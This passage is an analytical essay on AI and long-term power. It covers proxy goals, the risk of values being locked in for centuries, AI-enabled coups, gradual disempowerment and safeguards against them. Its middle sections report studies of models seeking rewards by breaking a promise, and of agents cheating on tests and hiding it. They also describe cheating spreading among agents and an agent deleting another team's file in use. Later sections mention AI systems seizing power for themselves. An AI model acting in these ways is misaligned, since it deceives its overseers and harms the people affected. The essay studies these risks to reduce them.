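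A more modest plan is to build an aligned superintelligence and then ask it what to do about everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept that this makes sense for some problems. For example, if AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, there is little point in a slow manual search today. But they argue that other decisions will have to be made before they can be handed to such an AI. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people and institutions keep making decisions at their present speed. As an illustration, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days if events had moved ten times faster.

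Some problems may arise before any AI is good enough to solve them. For instance, AI might disrupt public debate before anyone has an AI that can competently govern such disruption. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and early rules tend to stay in place. The last major agreement on outer space has lasted almost sixty years with hardly any change.

Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. For example, two countries might be racing to build superintelligence, one with a 20% chance of winning and the other with 80%, and the winner would control all the world's resources. If the value of a share of those resources is its square root, so that each extra slice matters less, a guaranteed fifth is worth 0.45 to the weaker country. Its gamble is worth only 0.2, so it should sign an agreement to share. The stronger country gains too, since a guaranteed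 four-fifths is worth 0.89 and its gamble 0.8. Once the stronger country has won, however, keeping the agreement would reduce the value it gets from 1 to 0.89, with nothing in return.

These reasons hold even if alignment succeeds completely, but they depend on how fast AI changes society. AI has advanced very fast in mathematics but spread much more slowly through the economy. If it keeps changing society slowly, governments will have more time to consult it before they must decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that leaders may not listen to it anyway, since they already have access to impartial experts and often choose advisers for loyalty.

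### Why a fifty-year goal is hard to give to a machine

Suppose a government asks an AI to make its people better off over the next fifty years. Developers train an AI by grading many attempts, and they can't wait fifty years to grade each one. They would have to grade the attempts on something available sooner, such as next year's incomes, survey answers or results in a simulated society. These are only proxies for how well off people would be over the full fifty years.

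A proxy can work well under gentle pressure and fail under strong pressure. Suppose that pushing a policy to strength x raises the measured result by 10x, while its true benefit is 10x − x², because it has side effects that nobody measures:

| Strength of policy | Measured result | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 16 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 200 | −200 |

A weak planner that could reach only a strength of 2 or 3 would do some good, but a much more capable one with the same goal would do enormous harm, even though its figures would look better than ever.

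Social scientists call this Goodhart's law or Campbell's law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of universities that judge scientists by their number of publications and get more papers, but of lower quality. Developers could add more measures, but Heylighen argues that no list would be complete. The things people care about interact in too many ways for any physical computer to evaluate all the combinations, and people are unaware of many of their own values until something violates them.

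The people whose lives the AI manages will also change their minds over fifty years. By 2076, an AI that kept to the values of 2026 might be imposing them on a population that had rejected them. China's government, similarly, no longer wants to reach its birth target from 1980. If the AI instead served whatever people wanted at the time, it could improve its results by making people easier to please, as the simulated recommenders did with their users.

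Governments that pursue bad goals usually survive by noticing the damage and changing course. This fails if the damage takes decades to appear, or if the AI has meanwhile become too powerful or too embedded in the economy to remove. A planner also can't rely on experience to learn which mistakes are irreversible, because the first one may leave no chance to apply the lesson.

### What AI systems do when they know how people grade them

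Even with a perfect proxy, an AI might learn to aim at a high grade rather than at what its developers intend. The two aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

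The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%. More training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would earn a reward. This dependence also increased on average across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Another model shifted towards its grader's supposed preferences by 33 percentage points, and by 86 points after other researchers had trained it to cheat.

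These versions of o3 never had the safety training given to finished models, and o3 is now several generations old, so the percentages may not describe current products. The finding matters here because Højmark and colleagues expect such a model to fail where oversight is absent, flawed or can no longer constrain it. Oversight of a fifty-year plan would be flawed from the start, because nobody can yet grade the plan's final result.

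Tests of finished models show cheating directly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. He also describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It achieved this goal, which did not account for other teams' needs, by deleting a large file that another team was still using.

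The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating if they try. Even so, an agent that cheats in 0.8% of tasks has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred independent tasks. Testers also count only the cheating they detect. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models Britain's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Nobody had told the models to cheat, and the institute describes its figures as lower bounds in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

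An AI that managed a country would probably consist of many agents working together, and cheating can spread among them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. By the time a supervisor catches one agent, it may therefore be too late to stop the rest.

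The experiments show that current training can produce a tendency to pursue grades at people's expense, and that developers have reduced it most where they can check the work. But the experiments used short tasks with known right answers, while a long-run planner would work on long tasks whose right answers aren't known. The results therefore can't show how likely such a planner would be to behave this way.

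### Corrigible systems, limited mandates and advice

One response is to build AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, a property researchers call corrigibility. Stuart Russell and others have shown that an AI could have a reason to accept this if it is unsure what people want. Suppose it has a plan with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The expected value is 2 if it acts at once and 0 if it does nothing. If the people in charge can tell which kind of plan it is, letting them decide raises the expected value to 6, because they will approve the good plan and stop the bad one.

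The argument depends on how well people can judge. If they judge correctly with probability a, letting them decide is worth 6a − 4(1 − a), which exceeds 2 only if a is above 0.6. People can probably judge next month's bus timetable that well, but they may do little better than chance on a plan whose effects appear in fifty years. In that case, an AI that reasoned this way would prefer to act without them. Developers could instead train an AI to accept correction whether or not it calculates that people are right. They would still have to make sure that it had learned to accept correction, and not just to appear to accept it because its graders reward that.

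A limited mandate reduces the damage a wrong goal can do. In the table above, capping the policy's strength at 4 would give a true benefit of 24, almost the best possible. This approach is supported by Ross Ashby's idea, which Heylighen recalls, that achieving a goal in the real world means keeping many variables within acceptable limits rather than pushing one as high as possible. Whoever chooses the limits won't know the true curve, but rough limits are much safer than none. Competition is a bigger obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that countries willing to take shortcuts on safety could grow faster, which would put pressure on the others to loosen their limits.

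An AI could also advise without acting, as Save 2050 is meant to do. Leaders could then compare its advice with a rival system's and reject both. This protection fails if they adopt every recommendation, because the AI is then in effect steering the country. That becomes more likely as the advice improves, since leaders who have done well by following an AI for ten years will have less reason, and perhaps less ability, to question it.

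Heylighen rejects the usual picture of the danger. He argues that language models produce outputs for others and have no drive to survive or dominate, unlike living things, which evolved to keep themselves going. He adds that the models have absorbed human values from the text they learned from. A machine that ignored those values and maximised a single quantity would face more possibilities than it could search, so he thinks the imaginary AI that turns the universe into paperclips could not exist.

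He has a good case against an AI that works out the perfect plan for a single goal, but a crude goal can do harm without a perfect plan. China's planners could not compute all the consequences of aiming for a population of 700 million, but they pursued stricter birth limits anyway. The o3 experiments also count against relying on values absorbed from text. The model had learned from a great deal of human writing about honesty, and it still broke its promise when it expected a reward.

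### Holding a course without foresight

All these responses assume that people will still be able to change course. Lock-in would remove that ability by making some values or rulers extremely hard to displace for a very long time. In their 2022 report *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals without loss, to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions of years or more, and to defend those institutions if enough of the world's powers backed them. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the report the best extended discussion of the subject.

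A dominant AI could steer a society by feedback control, which needs little foresight. It could keep one family in power, or one religion compulsory, by watching for deviations and suppressing them, without being able to predict what music people would listen to in a century or what they would invent. An outsider who knew the AI's goal could then forecast who would rule in a thousand years, while still being unable to forecast things the AI didn't control, such as next month's weather.

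Past rulers failed at this partly because they died and their successors had different goals. Software can avoid that problem. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists exact copying of both memories and code among the advantages of digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of it.

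Keeping several copies of a stored goal can protect it from random errors for billions of years. Suppose the goal takes a trillion bits to store, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given year. If a program compares seven copies every year and restores the majority version, a bit is lost only when at least four copies of it flip in the same year. The chance of that is about 35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴ per bit, so the stored goal would gain one wrong bit about every 29 billion years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, which would not hold if the comparison program had a flaw.

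### Where the argument could fail

Storing a goal exactly does not guarantee that an AI will always apply it the same way. A constitution can keep its wording for two centuries while judges change what it means. The regime could ask a saved copy of the original AI to interpret the goal, but the copy would first have to learn about a world its makers never imagined, which might alter its judgement. Training copies of o3 on different documents changed how often they broke a promise. Vaid changed agents' behaviour by letting them see what a teammate had done. Fresh copies would lack any bad habits their predecessors had picked up, but also anything useful they had learned. A regime might solve this by checking each updated copy against the original on thousands of test cases, although no test would cover a situation nobody had thought of.

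The AI and its backers must also be strong enough that no rival can overthrow them. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because competition has ended many regimes that had no intention of changing. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two routes to a world government that might be strong enough. One country could outgrow all the others combined during a period of explosive growth, or the major powers could agree to create a government to avoid a dangerous race. Neither has happened before. If several powers of similar strength survive, each may lock in its own system at home, but war and trade will keep pushing them to adapt.

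Suppressing deviation then has to succeed every year. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly risk of falling must be no more than about one in 1,400. For a million years, the limit is about one in 1.4 million. AI could lower the risk by watching everyone, detecting lies and replacing soldiers who might refuse orders. But such calculations depend on knowing the risk, and no record of past regimes could establish a figure so small.

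Some people think complexity rules out control on this scale. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It would still have to wait for experiments on systems it could not simulate precisely enough, such as weather, economies and societies, and the finite precision of its measurements would limit what it could predict and control. This is a strong objection to an AI that plans every event, as Asimov's Seldon nearly did, but it is weaker against lock-in, which needs control over only a few features of society. Genewein and colleagues also caution that these general limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing.

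Complexity is a bigger problem when the regime has to deal with surprises. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, it needs a response to every kind of threat it may face, including weapons and ideas that do not exist yet. It could reduce the number of threats by banning research and forbidding people to organise, but the society would then discover less and might be helpless against a new disease or a failure in the AI itself. Popper thought a government needs free critics to learn of its mistakes, and a regime that had silenced them would depend on its AI to notice every mistake.

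Its rulers must also keep wanting the same thing, or be unable to change it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI may let people make commitments that nobody can revoke, even if everyone involved comes to regret them. Believers could perhaps alter their own minds, and their children's, to make doubt much harder. The same methods could protect something most people value, such as a ban on biological weapons, so lock-in is not necessarily bad. But whoever uses them has to be right about what later generations should be unable to change.

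Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because societies could become stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls that claim a weak point of his case and describes his own treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The later report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman is much more thorough, but it mainly shows that lock-in is technically possible, not that anyone will attempt it and succeed.

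Even much shorter periods would be serious. A regime with a one-in-200 chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting at least about 138 years, longer than anyone alive at its start could expect to live. To last that long, it would need only a large enough lead in AI over everyone who might oppose it, not perfect copies or settled galaxies.

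## Who would hold the power: AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment

An AI system that did exactly what its controllers wanted could still be dangerous to everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, treats a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate risk from a takeover by the AI itself. Always knowing what was coming next month would give those people a large advantage, so they would not need forecasts decades ahead. AI systems can already forecast events months ahead about as well as the best human forecasters.

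### What a private forecast is worth

Suppose a market sells a series of contracts at 50 cents each, and each pays $1 if some event happens. One trader has a system that picks out events with a 60% chance. If the trader bets a fifth of their money each time, their money will typically grow by about 2% per bet, reaching about 7.5 times the original sum after a hundred bets. This advantage depends on no one else having the system. If everyone had it, the price would rise to 60 cents and the profit would disappear.

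Early knowledge of unrest also lets a government suppress it with fewer police. Suppose a protest is coming in one of ten cities, and stopping it takes 500 police. The government would need 5,000 police to cover all ten cities, but only 500 if it knew where the protest would be. Publishing the forecast might help the protesters change their plans, but they would still have no police force of their own. Similarly, a president who knows which of twenty allies is about to defect can save money by buying off or dismissing that one instead of paying all twenty to stay loyal.

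A ruler can also use forecasts that would be too inaccurate for a fair court. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million would organise a protest, and a system flags 90 of them along with 1% of everyone else. It flags about 10,000 people, of whom fewer than one in a hundred is an organiser. A ruler who doesn't mind punishing innocent people could detain them all, and might never learn how poor the forecast was, because detainees cannot show that they would have stayed at home.

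### Surveillance and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence on whether AI helps autocrats stay in control. The researchers studied local police purchases of facial-recognition software in China. According to Space Daily, they found 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 in a database of world news, and examined almost 3 million government contracts.

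When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest, not forecasting it. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day. This estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

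It is harder to tell whether the software reduced unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might suggest that it causes protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how areas responded to weather that tends to bring people onto the streets. This weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other parts of government had no such effect, so the difference is less likely to be due to these places being richer or better run.

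The study counts unrest that appears in the news, so the result could partly mean that well-equipped police got better at keeping protests out of the news. Facial recognition is mainly a way of identifying people, and the data end before governments had today's AI. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. They found that police agencies which bought more of it later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs. Two years after a first police contract that followed local unrest, a software company had released about 49% more products, including some for ordinary businesses. Repression was helping to fund better AI, which could make repression easier.

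### Coups that need fewer people

In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow put tanks on the streets, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the need for others' cooperation has always limited would-be dictators, and that AI could remove this limit. Rulers need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. If AI systems can do all of this, a small group could seize power and keep it, even in an established democracy.

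Suppose that each person who learns of a plot independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 500 people then has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one that needs five people, with AI doing the rest of the work, has a 95% chance. Large plots do better than this calculation suggests because real conspirators do not decide independently. Soldiers, for example, often obey because they expect others to. Copies of a single AI model would be even less independent. They might all obey or all refuse, so whoever trained the model would in effect decide for a whole army of them.

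Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors. Leaders might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone at an AI company might give its models a secret loyalty, which would spread to every army and ministry that used them. And a few people might have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons research or hacking. Heads of government, military commanders and heads of AI companies are among those who could exploit these risks.

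Under the safeguards proposed against these risks, developers would train their models to refuse to help with a coup. AI in government and the armed forces would have to obey the law, whoever gave the orders. Outside auditors would check models for secret loyalties. Companies would stop any employee, including the chief executive, from using the strongest systems unobserved. They would also tell the public what those systems can do and share access with several bodies that could check one another.

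Several things could prevent such a coup. Armies may be slow to replace soldiers with machines, and rival commanders and foreign governments would have AI of their own. The plotters would also have to trust their AI system, because one that could take over a country for them might be able to keep it for itself, and they would already have removed the people who could stop it. Although that risk should worry a careful plotter, it does little to protect everyone else. The argument doesn't establish how likely these coups are, but it does give governments a reason to decide whom military AI will obey before they come to depend on it.

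### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to take it from them. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may be more important, and that we overlook it because we have never been without it.

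Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Businesses make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that keep their workers will lose to companies that don't. The change could begin before AI can do a job, because students and employers who expect AI to take over the job will stop investing in the skills it needs.

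Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 8%. If GDP starts at 100, workers' total income rises from 60 to 80, so they are a third better off. But businesses that once earned most of their money by selling to workers have much less reason to consider what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

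*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a possible intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects different values than the work of people without AI, a growing share of what a society produces will reflect those different values.

Culture also still depends on people. An idea can spread even if it harms its believers, but an idea that destroys them usually disappears with them. If AI systems create and pass on ideas among themselves, this limit no longer applies. A small example came in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an emotional and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make another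 company's model behave like Sydney.

Because states have needed their people, they have treated them better than they otherwise might have. Suppose a school programme costs $25 million and raises its pupils' future earnings by $100 million. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $30 million, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to pay for it. If AI makes the pupils' skills worth a tenth as much, the government gets back only $3 million, and the programme depends on the ruler's kindness or the voters' power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in mass education, and that both countries became democracies about two generations later.

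Attempts to solve one of these problems can make another worse. If AI takes most jobs, voters might ask the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for money just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes. If the state also had AI that could predict and prevent unrest, people could no longer pressure it by threatening to revolt.

### What oil states suggest

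Some governments already rely mostly on income that their citizens do not produce. Political scientists call these rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of what happens when a government doesn't need to tax its people. It can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and its citizens take less part in politics.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on tokens (the units of text that AI models process), claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for subsidies and public jobs. Both countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, because most citizens live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed.

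Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those which depended on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) instead followed countries over many decades and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as their income from oil and minerals grew. Some oil exporters may be less democratic because their institutions were already weak before they found oil. Norway was an established democracy when it began to earn oil money, and it has remained one.

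If strong institutions can protect a country from the effects of oil, they might also protect it from the effects of AI, at least for a time. But the danger from AI may be greater. Oil states still need people to staff their police, courts and armies, and those people can refuse orders, while an AI-run state might not need them.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios describe changes that each make the next one worse but leave out opposition, although people have often fought over how technology should be used. He argues that expectations alone could cause an upheaval, as people organise for or against advanced AI before it exists. He seems right that disempowerment is much less certain than these scenarios make it look. But opposition may change how disempowerment happens without preventing it. The Chinese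 evidence suggests that governments can respond to unrest by buying technology that makes later unrest less likely.

Other critics think people could stay rich and powerful by owning shares in AI companies and having AI advisers invest for them, so losing their wages would matter less. This would help those who own enough, but if the state seized their investments or a new industry made them worthless, they could not earn the money back through wages, as workers can today. The English landed aristocracy held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost much of its power to entrepreneurs.

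It is also unclear why presidents and company heads would let themselves lose power if their AI systems were obedient and gave honest advice. If they wouldn't, gradual disempowerment requires either AI that is not really under control or a few people who gain the power that everyone else loses. The usual reply is that competition can force leaders to give up control anyway, because an executive who insists on understanding every decision may lose to one who doesn't. A leader may also be content to stay rich for life and leave the long-term consequences to others.

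British history offers some evidence for both sides. Tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it, so formal authority can outlast real power by centuries. But kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's army defeated Charles I and Parliament had him executed, and James II fled after an invasion. Today's leaders would probably also notice a similar loss and fight it. Ordinary citizens could still lose power whoever won, because the leaders would be fighting to keep their own.

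### Sharing access and dividing control

Kulveit and colleagues propose better public forecasting tools, such as prediction markets on what would follow from different decisions, so that people can see where their society is heading and try to change its course. Public forecasts would remove much of the advantage of having secret ones, as they do for a trader, but they would help less when only a police force or an army can act on the forecast.

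People may also need access to the AI itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to spread data centres and chip production among themselves, and want many groups to be able to use the best models. Present access is fragile. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models. Within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer. But wide access also gives the models to people who want to build weapons.

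Dividing control among several AI systems can help or do harm, depending on how a government arranges it. Suppose an army buys AI systems from three companies, and each system has an independent 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty. If any one system could seize power, using three would raise the risk of a coup from 10% to 27%. If all three had to agree before the army could act, the risk would fall to 0.1%, but one faulty system could stop the army from defending the country. Requiring two of the three to agree would put the risk at 2.8%, and one faulty system couldn't block the army. These figures don't hold if the three companies trained their systems on the same contaminated data.

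### Models that refuse

Anthropic included a limit of this kind in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude. Anthropic writes there that people who seize power illegitimately have needed "many hands", and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair and open, and whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold the powerful to account. Helping anyone gain extreme and illegitimate control over a society is among the few things the constitution rules out absolutely.

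This directly addresses the worry about AI soldiers and officials, but it has gaps. A model may be given only one harmless-looking part of a plan, such as a list of staff or a delivery schedule. The constitution covers Claude models for general use but does not fully apply to some of Anthropic's specialised models. Under the constitution, Claude should also not undermine legitimate human efforts to correct or retrain it. That is a sensible precaution while nobody can be sure that a model's values are good, but the refusal then lasts only as long as the people who control the training want it to. Outsiders would need to inspect the training to know that it follows the written rules.

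### International control, resilience and competition

Many remedies for gradual disempowerment would cost money or weaken a country's military. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems can own. They regard such limits as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

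Suppose two countries each gain 3 points by removing human oversight from their companies and armies, and each loses 5 when the other does so. Each country is 3 points better off without oversight, whatever its rival does. But if both remove it, each ends up 2 points worse off than if neither had. This is why some people think refusing to steer is not neutral. Kulveit and colleagues quote a study of competition between states that argues "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Competition once favoured states that educated their citizens and gave them rights, because that made the states stronger, but with advanced AI it might favour states that don't need their citizens.

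An international authority could in theory end such a race. If it ran the most powerful AI systems itself, anyone who captured it would have no rivals, which is the main objection to a singleton. A much weaker body could instead inspect data centres and check that countries follow agreed rules. It would be less tempting to capture, but it would find it harder to make a superpower comply.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit how fast AI transforms society, however quickly its capabilities improve. They think institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose, and this limit would give institutions time to adapt. Against concentrated power, resilience might mean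 courts that can enforce rulings against an AI company, or hospitals and banks that can switch to another supplier overnight. Such measures would help whether the threat came from a president, a company or a faulty system, so nobody would need to forecast which.

Resilience has its own incentive problem. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that organisations spend too little on it because a few of them bear the cost while everyone benefits a little. A bank that pays for a second AI supplier protects its customers and the wider economy, but it may lose business to a cheaper bank that relies on one. Somebody would have to require all banks to have a second supplier, which brings back the need for some collective control.

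*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls all the known options horrible, especially for anyone who rejects every collective way of steering the future. But the two countries in the example would need only one rule about human oversight, a way to check it and a penalty larger than the 3 points gained by cheating. They could do this without a ruler to choose their future. Countries could add other rules as they discovered other races they wanted to stop, and each rule would leave most decisions with whoever already made them. Competition would still steer everything the rules didn't cover, including problems nobody had noticed yet.
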